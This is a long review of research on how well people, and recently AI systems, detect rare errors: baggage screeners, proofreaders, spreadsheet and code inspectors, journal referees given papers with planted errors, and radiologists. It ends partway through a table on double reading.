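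In an older laboratory study, Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence did not change how well radiologists told abnormal images from normal ones. This also seemed to show that radiologists were not subject to the effect. But when the researchers reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which according to Evans and colleagues is consistent with a shift in criterion.

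### Remedies that failed or raised false alarms

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists many failed attempts to reduce the effect. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Neither making them wait before they answered nor showing them the image in two halves eliminated the effect. People who knew that a camera was recording them found more targets overall, but the effect was just as large.

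Researchers disagree about whether adding a second searcher helps. Chen and Howe say that in experiments Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues count the same experiments, and a later one of Kunar's own, as cases where a second searcher helped.

People no longer missed rare targets more often when Taylor and colleagues asked them to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was there. But people then pick something in every image, so an airport using this method would have to open every bag. The effect came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva had people decide afterwards whether the item they chose was a target, which suggests that much of the effect arises in that decision.

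Kunar and colleagues tried to influence the motivation of untrained volunteers who were looking for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. They falsely told some volunteers that they were missing around 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. These volunteers then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change. In another experiment, volunteers received discouraging feedback about both misses and false alarms. Their misses did not fall, and their false alarms rose.

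Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not people searching mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses in mammograms, but it might add little for radiologists, who already know why they are looking. Paying people more for finding rare targets also helps somewhat, but Hadjipanayi and colleagues found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that prevalence influenced people more than reward did.

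Training can improve sensitivity, so that people make fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* found that novices got better at screening baggage after learning to recognize harmless items. But training doesn't always reduce misses. Over four sessions, the novices in the lung experiment cut their false alarms from 9% to 2%, while their miss rate stayed at 5% to 7%.

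Employers could also select people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students several short tests and a search for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Five measures, including visual memory and introversion, together accounted for more than half of the variation in the students' search scores. The best predictor was the score on the same search with the T in 50% of displays, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. That test needs only 54 displays, plus some practice. Nobody has yet shown that it would identify good radiologists or baggage screeners, whose targets vary far more than a letter does.

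### Planted targets

A more promising approach is to make targets less rare by deliberately adding some. In one of the 2007 experiments, people searched 1,000 simulated bags at a prevalence of 2%. Wolfe and colleagues interrupted them with ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback only during the bursts. According to Chen and Howe, the miss rate in the ordinary bags was then no higher than in the bursts. But false alarms rose and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly changed the criterion. Their effect also fades within a few dozen images.

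Becker and colleagues scattered the planted targets through the work instead. Students searched for a T among 12 letters, and the T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. The researchers mixed in 50 "probe" displays that always contained a T, and after each one a red circle showed the students where it was. The students then found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms, and did about as well as others who had a single burst.

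In the next experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of displays. When all the probes contained one of the two letters, students found that letter more often but did not get better at finding the other. The 2007 experiments had given some evidence of this limit. Frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rare tool, but putting a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a rare gun.

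Eye tracking suggested that the probes worked mostly by directing attention, a third route besides the quitting threshold and the criterion. With probes, students inspected about as many items as before when no target was present (roughly 17 out of 24), but they looked first at those that resembled the letter they had seen most often in probes. They missed a target because they never looked at it in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%. In the last experiment, probes helped even without feedback, but only with the frequently probed letter. Feedback extended some of the benefit to the other letter.

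Many countries already require something similar at airports. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, a bomb or another threat into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fictitious. Managers use the results to monitor screeners, and in the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

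Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. The performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how large the benefit is or which settings produce it. The letter experiments suggest that the system helps most with threats that resemble the pictures in its library. If so, a screener's score on projected threats may overstate their ability to detect unfamiliar ones. But a varied library might lead screeners to look for weapons in general, which experiments with two letters could not test.

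Chen and Howe asked whether breast screening would do better with planted cases than with a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe tested students on artificial images, comparing this arrangement with one in which a single person searched each image and used the time saved to search "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target. There were about seven catch trials for every ten ordinary images, which raised the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. In both arrangements, a target counted as found only if two people had reported it.

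When the targets were letters, catch trials probably increased hits, and there was weak evidence that they improved sensitivity. Chen and Howe then switched to blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with two readers. Each experiment had only seven pairs of readers, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone undetected.

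Planted targets may help less when people easily mistake harmless things for targets, which would explain why the results with letters and discs differ. Becker's students hardly ever mistook another letter for a T, so they could become readier to report one with almost no extra false alarms. Blurred discs are easy to confuse with their background, as are many tumours, so Chen and Howe advise against trying catch trials in a clinic.

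The mammogram study's results can be used to estimate how many more false alarms planted cases might cause. Suppose that planted cases made radiologists perform in the clinic as they had in the laboratory, and that the rates for the test cases applied to ordinary patients. Among 10,000 women, 30 of them with cancer, the radiologists would then find about 5 more cancers and wrongly flag about 700 more healthy women.

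## Proofreaders, spreadsheet checkers and code inspectors

People find most misspellings, fewer wrong words and very few omissions. A misspelling such as "ther" is visible to anyone who looks closely, just as a gun is visible in an X-ray image of a bag even when other objects obscure it. A reader will notice "form" in place of "from" only by following the sentence, because both are real words. If a spreadsheet leaves out a cost, nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the checker has to work out what should be there.

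### Rates for different kinds of error

Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheet errors at the University of Hawaii, has compiled detection rates from many kinds of work. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), Panko gives the following figures:

| Error | Example | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that makes no word | "ther" for "there" | 85–95% |
| Wrong word, correctly spelled | "love" for "live" | about 70% |
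| Slip in a spreadsheet | mistyped number, wrong cell | 85–99% |
| Wrong formula | incorrect calculation | 40–60% |
| Error in the overall model | missing cost | near 0% |

Panko calls the spreadsheet figures rough. They combine studies of people building spreadsheets with studies of people testing them. Panko says only that people find far fewer grammatical errors than wrong words. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen report that the 211 Danish high school students they studied noticed some kinds of grammatical error more than others.

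Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, found a smaller gap between the detection rates for misspellings and wrong words. Students at Michigan State University proofread essays of about 500 words, each with ten planted misspellings and ten planted wrong words. In three rounds of testing, they found 87%, 91% and 88% of the misspellings and 85%, 81% and 83% of the wrong words. The wrong words were probably easier to find than in ordinary proofreading because the students knew the essays contained planted errors, about one word in 25 contained an error, and Burgoyne avoided pairs that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there".

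Even a small gap matters, because spellcheckers now catch most misspellings and leave mostly the kind of errors that people are worse at finding.

### Prediction and familiarity

Readers' eyes pause for about a quarter of a second, then jump ahead about eight letters, and proficient readers skip up to a third of the words. They fill in the gaps from context and from what they already know about the text. They can also look straight at a wrong word and read the one they expected. So proofreaders, like factory inspectors, can miss an error either while searching for it or while deciding whether a word is wrong.

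Readers are most likely to skip short, common words. Burgoyne's students found 89% to 91% of the errors in nouns, verbs and other words that carry the content, but only 82% to 84% of those in words such as "of" and "or".

If readers miss errors because they predict words, knowing a text well could make them worse proofreaders by strengthening their predictions. It could also make them better, because they no longer have to work out what the text means and can pay more attention to the spelling. Burgoyne reviews experiments that support each idea.

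In 1983, Levy had people read short passages several times and then proofread versions that contained misspellings. They found about 10% more of the errors than people who were new to the passages, and they worked faster. Levy and colleagues reported in 1986 that familiarity also helped people find wrong words.

Daneman and Stainton reported in 1993 that students caught fewer errors in essays they had just written than in an essay by someone else. Students found about 70% of the errors in their own essays and about 83% in an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or about 90% if they had first read a correct version of it three times. Two weeks after writing, students did as well on their own essays as on a familiar essay by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that students know a freshly written essay too well and read it partly from memory. Each group in the first experiment had only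 ten students.

Burgoyne repeated that experiment with 63 students and found a difference in the opposite direction. Students found 89% of the errors in their own essays and 83% in someone else's, though the difference was just small enough to be due to chance. An eye tracker showed that students' eyes paused less often and made longer jumps when they read their own essays, as one would expect if they were relying on prediction, but they did not miss more errors.

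In a second experiment with 100 students, Burgoyne asked half of them to spend five minutes memorizing the essay before they proofread it. This seemed to hurt students checking their own essay (they found 83% of the errors, compared with 85% without memorizing) and to help those checking someone else's (89%, compared with 86%). Daneman and Stainton's theory predicts this pattern, but the differences are too small to confirm it.

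Across both experiments, students were 0.11 standard deviations worse at proofreading their own essays, with a 95% interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Authors may therefore be slightly worse at finding typing errors in their own work, but probably not by as much as was reported in 1993. All these experiments used errors that someone else had put into the text. Authors may find it much harder to spot mistakes that come from their own misunderstanding of the subject.

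### The number of errors in the text

Burgoyne's essays contained far more errors than most finished texts do. Since people searching images miss a larger share of rare targets, one might expect proofreaders to do worse when errors are few. Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, tested this on 216 students. They read 15 pages from a book about Canada, once only, and marked every word that was misspelled or did not fit the sentence. In the first ten pages, each of six groups faced a different number of errors:

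| Errors per five pages | 6 | 9 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 71% | 73% | 78% | 86% | 85% | 79% |

For the last five pages, Ahr divided each group into thirds. Students given 6 errors found 75% of them, those given 30 found 74%, and those given 120 found 80%. These differences could be due to chance. The number of errors in the first ten pages also made no reliable difference.

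The rise in detection over the first ten pages is statistically significant but still uncertain, because all 36 students in a group read the same errors. One or two hard errors could lower the whole group's rate, especially when there were only six errors. The group with 15 errors per five pages found 87% of them in the first five pages but only 70% in the next five, even though the density was the same.

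People searching images also raise more false alarms when targets are common, but Ahr's students showed no clear trend. Each group averaged between three and six false alarms per student over the first ten pages. This experiment is therefore only weak evidence for a low-prevalence effect in proofreading. It also did not test rare errors, since even the cleanest version had more than one per page.

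Ahr's results show more consistently that some typing errors are easier to see than others. Students found 88% of wrong letters ("wark" for "work"), 80% of swapped neighbouring letters and 74% of missing letters ("yor" for "your"). The order was the same in all three parts of the text.

### Danish newspapers

In *Man or machine*, Bick, Blom and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and software found natural errors in printed newspapers. Three language professionals and DanProof, a Danish spelling and grammar checker, each checked about 100,000 words from 1999 and another 100,000 from 2019. The researchers then discussed everything any of the four had flagged, consulted the official spelling dictionary, and counted 520 real errors in the 1999 articles and 230 in the 2019 articles.

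| Checker | Errors found, 1999 | Errors found, 2019 | Correct flags, 1999 | Correct flags, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreader A | 46% | 41% | 95% | 98% |
| Proofreader B | 48% | 36% | 88% | 91% |
| Proofreader C | 57% | 44% | 97% | 100% |
| DanProof | 73% | 72% | 83% | 64% |

(The conclusion of the article gives the proofreaders' detection rate as 43% to 64%, but those are the shares they missed.)

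The proofreaders found a much smaller share of errors than the students did in the experiments with planted errors. Their true rates are even lower if all four checkers missed any errors in the articles. The newspapers had most likely run a spellchecker or employed a proofreader before printing, which would have removed many of the easy errors.

That may also explain why the proofreaders did worse on the 2019 articles. Errors were less than half as common in them, which may have contributed, but a larger share of the errors were also of a harder kind. Grammatical errors and missing, extra or wrong words made up 29% of the total in 2019, up from 16% in 1999. DanProof had trouble with some of these too, catching 46% of the missing, extra and wrong words in 1999 and 35% in 2019, compared with 85% and 73% of the misspellings.

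Together, the three proofreaders found 84% of the errors in 1999 and 76% in 2019, and only DanProof found the rest. If their misses had been independent, they would have found 88% and 79%, so adding a third reader helped almost as much as it would have with independent misses. Bick and colleagues recommend combining several proofreaders with software. The software finds errors that people overlook, and people can dismiss its false alarms, which made up more than a third of its flags in 2019. DanProof uses grammatical rules, so its rates do not apply to checkers based on language models.

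### Spreadsheets

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko had 60 students look for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three to inspect it again, and the groups reported 83%. But no group found an error that all its members had missed, and one group left out an error that a member had found. The groups did better only because they pooled their members' lists, which they could have done without meeting.

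Three people who each had an independent 63% chance of finding each error would together find 95% of the errors on average (1 − 0.37³). The groups probably fell short of this because some errors were much harder to find than others. If each person had a 79% chance of finding each of six errors and a 15% chance of finding each of the other two, one person would still find 63% on average, but three people would find only 84%. Panko found that some types of error were especially hard to detect, and the groups improved most on these.

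Other researchers have found similar rates. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), Panko reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Rates vary widely between errors. In 2004, Anderson asked experienced spreadsheet developers to look for 14 planted errors. Fewer than 60% of them found even the simplest ones. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%. Software that scans spreadsheets for suspicious formulas caught only 27% of Anderson's errors.

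*Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) describes an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which expertise made little difference to how many errors people found. Certified accountants found slightly more errors than people without that qualification. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than inexperienced ones but found almost exactly the same share of the errors.

People may be much worse at catching their own mistakes. For *Hitting the Wall* (1996), Panko asked 72 students each to build a spreadsheet to price a wall. Two workers would need three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, and the students had to add benefits, materials and profit. Of the 72 spreadsheets, 27 were wrong. They contained 30 errors, 17 of them omissions, and 11 students forgot that there were two workers. That omission lowers the price of a brick wall from $1,373 to $998, but every formula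 still works and no cell looks odd.

Nineteen of the students with wrong spreadsheets then checked them, after 20 minutes of instruction in checking. Only three (16%) corrected their spreadsheet, and with so few students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 40%. Panko suspected that whatever had led the students to make an error also kept them from seeing it. But someone else might have missed many of these errors too, because they were not typical: most were omissions, and all had already escaped the students' notice while they were building the spreadsheet.

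Checkers tend not to realize how much they miss. The 60 students in the 1999 experiment were overconfident after inspecting the spreadsheet individually. Panko also describes developers who had spent so much time testing their spreadsheets that they could not see how there might be an error. He attributes this to people remembering the errors they have corrected but not knowing how many remain. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* reports that people became less overconfident when they learned what percentage of students had made errors on the same task.

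Even a good checker leaves a large spreadsheet with a substantial risk of error. If 2% of formulas are wrong, at the low end of Panko's estimates, a spreadsheet with 100 different formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A checker who finds 60% of the errors reduces the share of wrong formulas to 0.8% and the chance of at least one error to 55%. When auditors and other inspectors examined 85 working spreadsheets in detail, often spending several days on each, they found errors in 94% of them.

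### Program code

Software companies have long used a formal method for inspecting code, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. The programmer first explains to a small team what a piece of code should do and takes them through it. Each member then looks for errors alone, usually for no more than about two hours. The team meets again to agree on which reported errors are real and how serious they are, but does not try to fix them. They record the results, which is why so much data on code inspection exists.

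According to Panko, a team typically finds 60% to 80% of the errors in one round of code inspection. His estimates for a single inspector are less consistent. He gave about 40% in 2006, 40% to 60% in 2008 and 20% to 40% in 2016, even though the 2006 and 2016 figures rest partly on the same experiments. It seems safe to say only that a programmer who inspects code alone will miss a large share of the errors, probably more than half. All these figures are for code that people wrote.

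Code inspectors find fewer errors when they read faster or when the piece of code is too long. Panko (2016) puts the best pace at about 100 lines an hour and says inspectors should stop after about an hour because the work is exhausting. At that pace, one person would need about 100 sessions to read a program of 10,000 lines, and four people who each read all of it would spend about 400 hours in total.

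One round of checking rarely removes enough errors from code. Panko reports that 2% to 5% of lines contain an error before testing and 0.1% to 0.3% after several rounds. To get from 3% to 0.2%, a company has to remove 93% of the errors. Two rounds that each caught 70% of the errors present would remove 91%, and three would remove 97%. But in practice, errors that survive one round are likely to be harder to find in the next, so companies also run the program on test cases to check its results. A 2004 study found that software teams at Microsoft spent 40% to 60% of their time on testing.

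### Typing data twice

People who copy data from paper into a computer can catch most of their errors without reading more carefully. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to three methods of entering 30 sheets of data. Some typed everything once. Others typed it once and then compared the screen with the paper, a method called visual checking. The rest typed everything twice and used a computer to find where the two versions differed.

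Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than typing the data once without a check. The remaining errors gave two-thirds of the students who checked by eye a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistent the answers to a questionnaire's questions are with one another. Some values were wrong by more than 0.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

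*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data as double entry, and people who read the data aloud also did better than those who checked by eye. Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to stop using visual checking.

Double entry works because a computer compares the two versions, so nobody has to notice the error unaided. An error escapes only if the typist makes the same mistake in the same place twice. Panko puts the accuracy of typing at 99.5% to 99.8%. Suppose a typist gets one entry in 200 wrong, and when both versions of an entry are wrong, they match one time in ten. Then only one entry in 400,000 will contain an error that the computer cannot detect (1/200 × 1/200 × 1/10). Real typists will do worse, because an illegible digit can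 mislead them both times.

Double entry cannot reveal mistakes in the paper original, and it works only when there is one correct version. Two people who summarize the same report, or write a program for the same purpose, will produce different texts even if neither makes a mistake, so a computer cannot find their errors by comparing the texts word for word.

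## Referees reading scientific papers with planted errors

A scientific paper has no single correct version to check it against, so someone has to judge whether its methods are sound and its conclusions follow. Journals ask a few researchers in the same field, called referees or peer reviewers, to read each submitted paper and advise the editor to accept it, request changes or reject it. Several medical journals have tested their referees by giving them papers with planted errors.

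### Three experiments at medical journals

In 1998, Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented report of a trial in which the drug propranolol seemed to relieve migraine. The report contained 10 major and 13 minor errors, and 203 of the reviewers returned a review. The same year, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, was about to publish. They sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports.

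The largest experiment also took place at the BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published trials of ways to organize clinical work. Reviewers received the papers one at a time, several months apart. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports in more detail which errors the reviewers found.

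| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | 3.4 | 34% |
| | | 13 minor | 3.0 | 23% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 607 at the outset | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Paper 2 | | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Paper 3 | | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Referees therefore reported between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Individuals varied a lot. Of Godlee's reviewers, 16% mentioned none of the eight weaknesses and nobody mentioned more than five. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of errors each referee found in Schroter's first paper. If every referee had had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4, so some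 referees must have been more able or more thorough than others.

Editors can tell to some extent which reviewers find more flaws. Callaham and colleagues found in 1998 that highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated ones. How often reviewers recommended acceptance or agreed with the journal's final decision poorly predicted how many flaws they found.

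Reviewers in Schroter's experiment most often found biased randomization, a way of assigning participants to treatments that favours one group. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context, perhaps because a referee can't find these by reading the methods closely. But referees also missed problems visible within the paper. In Baxt's experiment, 68% missed the fact that the results did not support the conclusions.

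### Blinding and training

Godlee's team tested whether referees find more weaknesses in a paper when they don't know who wrote it, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. Referees who didn't know the authors' names found 1.7 weaknesses on average if they signed and 2.1 if they didn't. The others found 1.8 if they signed and 1.9 if they didn't. The referees who didn't know the names were less likely to recommend rejection, though.

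One group of referees did not know they were in a study, and they did not perform significantly differently from the rest. This is some evidence that referees behave in these experiments much as they do at work.

Schroter's team randomly assigned reviewers to a day-long workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors on average, the workshop group 2.96 and the untrained group 2.13, so training raised the detection rate from 24% to about 34%. Six months later, the self-taught group found 3.37, the workshop group 3.18 and the untrained group 2.71. These differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for how well each group had done at the start. The gap narrowed because the untrained group's score rose more than the others'. Those reviewers may have partly caught up, or the third paper may have suited them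 better.

Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of training for referees and concluded that the training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors.

### Referees who have already decided to reject

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had found enough to reject the paper. If so, the share of planted errors they reported would understate the share they noticed.

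That is unlikely to be the main reason for the low rates, because it would have led referees who recommended rejection to list fewer errors than the others, and they listed more. In Baxt's experiment, those who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who asked for revisions 30%, and those who recommended acceptance 17%. In Schroter's, over 60% of the referees who rejected a paper identified the biased randomization, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

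This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because noticing errors leads referees to reject a paper, and those who rejected it may have noticed even more than they wrote down. The 82 referees in Baxt's experiment who recommended acceptance or revision are more informative. They had good reason to mention every serious problem, since authors can only fix what they know about, yet they reported just 27% of the major errors. If they reported everything they noticed, then for referees as a whole to have noticed half of the major errors, those who recommended rejection would have had to notice about 66% and report only 39%. That is possible, but it would mean they left out a large share of the major errors they noticed.

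The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarizes an editorial that mentions an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95% of 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. They found about two each, roughly as many as Godlee's reviewers found among eight weaknesses, so people may well tire of listing errors after the first few. But Baxt's reviewers listed about six of 23, and the errors in the three experiments differed too much for a close comparison.

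Whether referees reject a bad paper may matter more to an editor than whether they list everything wrong with it. About 70% of the reviewers who stayed in Schroter's experiment recommended rejecting the first paper. If two such referees judge independently, there is a 9% chance that neither recommends rejection. A paper with one serious error is much more likely to get through, because two referees who each have a 29% chance of finding the error will both miss it about half the time.

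### Missing information and checklists

Referees also have to notice what a paper leaves out. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) tested this with omissions that were already in the papers, not planted. Each of 119 early-career reviewers, mostly physicians, checked a report of a randomized trial using an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what such reports should contain. Only 16% of the reviewers had been trained in refereeing.

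The early-career reviewers identified 84% of the inadequately reported items, while the journals' usual referees identified 19%. They also criticized 37% of the adequately reported items, compared with 20% for the usual referees. Sensitivity (d′) was therefore about 1.3 for the early-career reviewers and practically zero for the usual referees, who were no more likely to comment on inadequately reported items than on adequately reported ones.

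The usual referees' result is less bad than it sounds, because nobody had asked them to go through the items one by one, and they may have spent their effort on other problems. Still, inexperienced people with a list found far more omissions than experienced people without one. A reminder may not help as much. Cochrane reports that emailing referees to check the items on a reporting checklist probably has little or no effect on how complete the papers are.

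### AI systems on the same kind of task

Researchers have recently given AI systems papers with planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Another AI model decided whether each of the systems' comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of the errors and matches by hand.

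All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about whether the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors selected the results that looked best.

If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. Adding more systems of the same sort is therefore unlikely to help much with these omissions. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors. The systems found some other omissions, but Litvak does not give a separate detection rate for them.

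Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. They made subtle, clear and blatant versions of four types of error. A subtle numerical error might be a number whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the main text, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Each copy of a paper contained only four errors.

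The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, and almost every system did better as errors became more blatant. The two weakest, small models trained on past reviews, caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

What the researchers asked for made a large difference. They gave three leading models either a single sentence, asking for a report like a journal referee's, or almost a thousand lines of instructions on what to check:

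| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The single-sentence instruction is closer to what journals usually ask of people. Longer instructions improved results, much as a checklist helped the early-career reviewers, which suggests that human referees might also find more errors if editors told them exactly what to look for.

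Checking the cited papers also helped in astrophysics. None of the models in the table caught more than 22% of the errors about what a cited paper had found. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, Skepthical, caught 47% because it always retrieved the cited papers and checked the claims against them. Another system, which could retrieve the papers but never did, caught 27%. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature better, retrieval gave no clear advantage.

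### False alarms and the comparison with people

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and about seven of those 51 concerned planted errors. The others may have been valid criticisms of the original papers, mistakes or a mixture. An author or editor would have to read all of them to find out.

Zubeldia and colleagues checked what the systems reported in copies without planted errors. For most systems, less than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. Mathematical criticisms were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are shares of the problems reported, not of the correct statements in the papers, so they can't be used to calculate d′. AI models made most of the judgements about whether a reported problem was false, with some help from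 software that checked calculations.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a system based on GPT-5, which caught 60% of 90 planted errors. It also reported 316 mistakes in 60 published papers on AI, and human researchers confirmed 263 of these (83%). About one report in six was a false alarm, even after a second model had filtered the reports to remove false ones.

The best AI systems' detection rates are about twice those of the medical referees, but no experiment here gave people and machines the same papers. The medical referees had to judge the design of clinical trials, while Zubeldia and colleagues chose objective errors confined to one place. Litvak, on the other hand, made the psychology errors harder to find after the models had caught nearly all of the first set. The comparison also depends on which models were tested. Litvak ran the tests between March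 and June 2026, and newer models have come out since.

Bianchi and colleagues ran their system for finding mistakes on 2,500 papers that had already passed peer review, and it reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. If 83% of these were real and the system found 60% of all mistakes, the average paper contained about 6.5 (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.6). This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from planted errors, which may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the 83% comes from 60 papers that people checked, in all of which the system had reported something potentially serious.

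Most of the mistakes were minor, and referees may have noticed some without mentioning them. Before publication, authors also usually correct the mistakes that referees point out, so the number left in published papers does not show what share the referees caught.

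## Radiologists and the second reading of images

Errors are easier to study in radiology than in most of medicine because X-ray images stay on file, so a colleague can read them again years later and compare the two reports. Leo Henry Garland, a radiologist in California, drew attention to these errors in a series of articles that began in 1949. According to Garland, experienced radiologists missed 30% of the chest X-rays that showed disease and wrongly flagged 2% of the normal ones. When they read the same films again, they disagreed with their own first reading 20% of the time. A well-known professor of radiology hoped that Garland would give up this research because it was bad for morale.

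Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about +0.8, close to the values for the microchip inspectors. The radiologists could tell diseased lungs from healthy ones fairly well but were reluctant to report disease.

### Two error rates

Radiologists make errors in an average of 3% to 5% of the examinations they read in daily work, according to figures cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) that radiologists still quote. The average rises to about 30% in retrospective studies, most of which use only abnormal images.

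Both figures can describe the same radiologist. The clerk who missed 30% of the wrong invoices likewise missed errors in only 3% of all invoices. If 100 films in a batch of 1,000 are abnormal, and a radiologist misses 30 of them and wrongly flags 18 (2%) of the 900 normal ones, the radiologist makes 48 errors, which is 4.8% of all films.

A 30% miss rate on abnormal films fits the everyday error rate of 3% to 5% only if about one film in ten is abnormal, and in hospitals the share can be much higher. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024) studied a Dutch general hospital where radiologists reported something abnormal on 31% of chest X-rays. With a 30% miss rate, they would have missed an abnormality on at least 9% of all films, well above 3% to 5%. So everyday abnormalities are probably easier to find than those in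 the retrospective studies. The everyday rate may also be too low, because it comes from colleagues who re-read ordinary examinations and miss things too. If they notice only 70% of the misses, they will count 21 in 1,000 films when there were 30.

Many retrospective studies start with patients who turned out to have cancer and look for signs of it on their earlier images. Brady lists one in which radiologists had failed to report 40% of lung cancers on earlier X-rays, and another in which 90% of the lung cancers that screening found were visible in hindsight on earlier films. In one case, the earlier film was more than four years old.

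Knowing the outcome makes such signs much easier to see. In a 1993 study of women with breast cancer, reviewers who did not know about the cancer found evidence of it on 41% of the earlier mammograms, and reviewers who knew found it on 75% of the same images. A miss rate based on the second figure would be almost twice as high as one based on the first.

### Errors of seeing and errors of interpretation

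Radiologists make a perceptual error when they fail to notice an abnormality that is visible in hindsight, and a cognitive error when they notice it but misjudge what it means. Factory inspection has a similar distinction between search and decision. Brady attributes 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors to perception and the rest to interpretation. Some perceptual errors happen because radiologists stop searching after they find one abnormality.

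The share of errors that are perceptual rather than interpretive depends on the images and on who classifies the errors. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) includes a study of CT scans of injured patients in which 26% of the discrepancies were perceptual and 70% were interpretive. In another study, of scans from outside hospitals, 64% were perceptual. A radiologist who saw a spot and dismissed it as harmless without mentioning it leaves the same report as one who never saw it, so some errors classified as perceptual may be errors of judgement.

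More information about the patient seems to help only a little. Five experienced radiologists read the same set of X-rays twice, five months apart, first without clinical information and then with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%.

### How often two radiologists disagree

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading, in which two radiologists read the same images. They left out mammography, other screening and the checking of trainees' reports. The share of examinations with a significant discrepancy between the two readings ranged from 0.4% to 22%, as these examples from their review illustrate:

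| Images | Second reader | Significant discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
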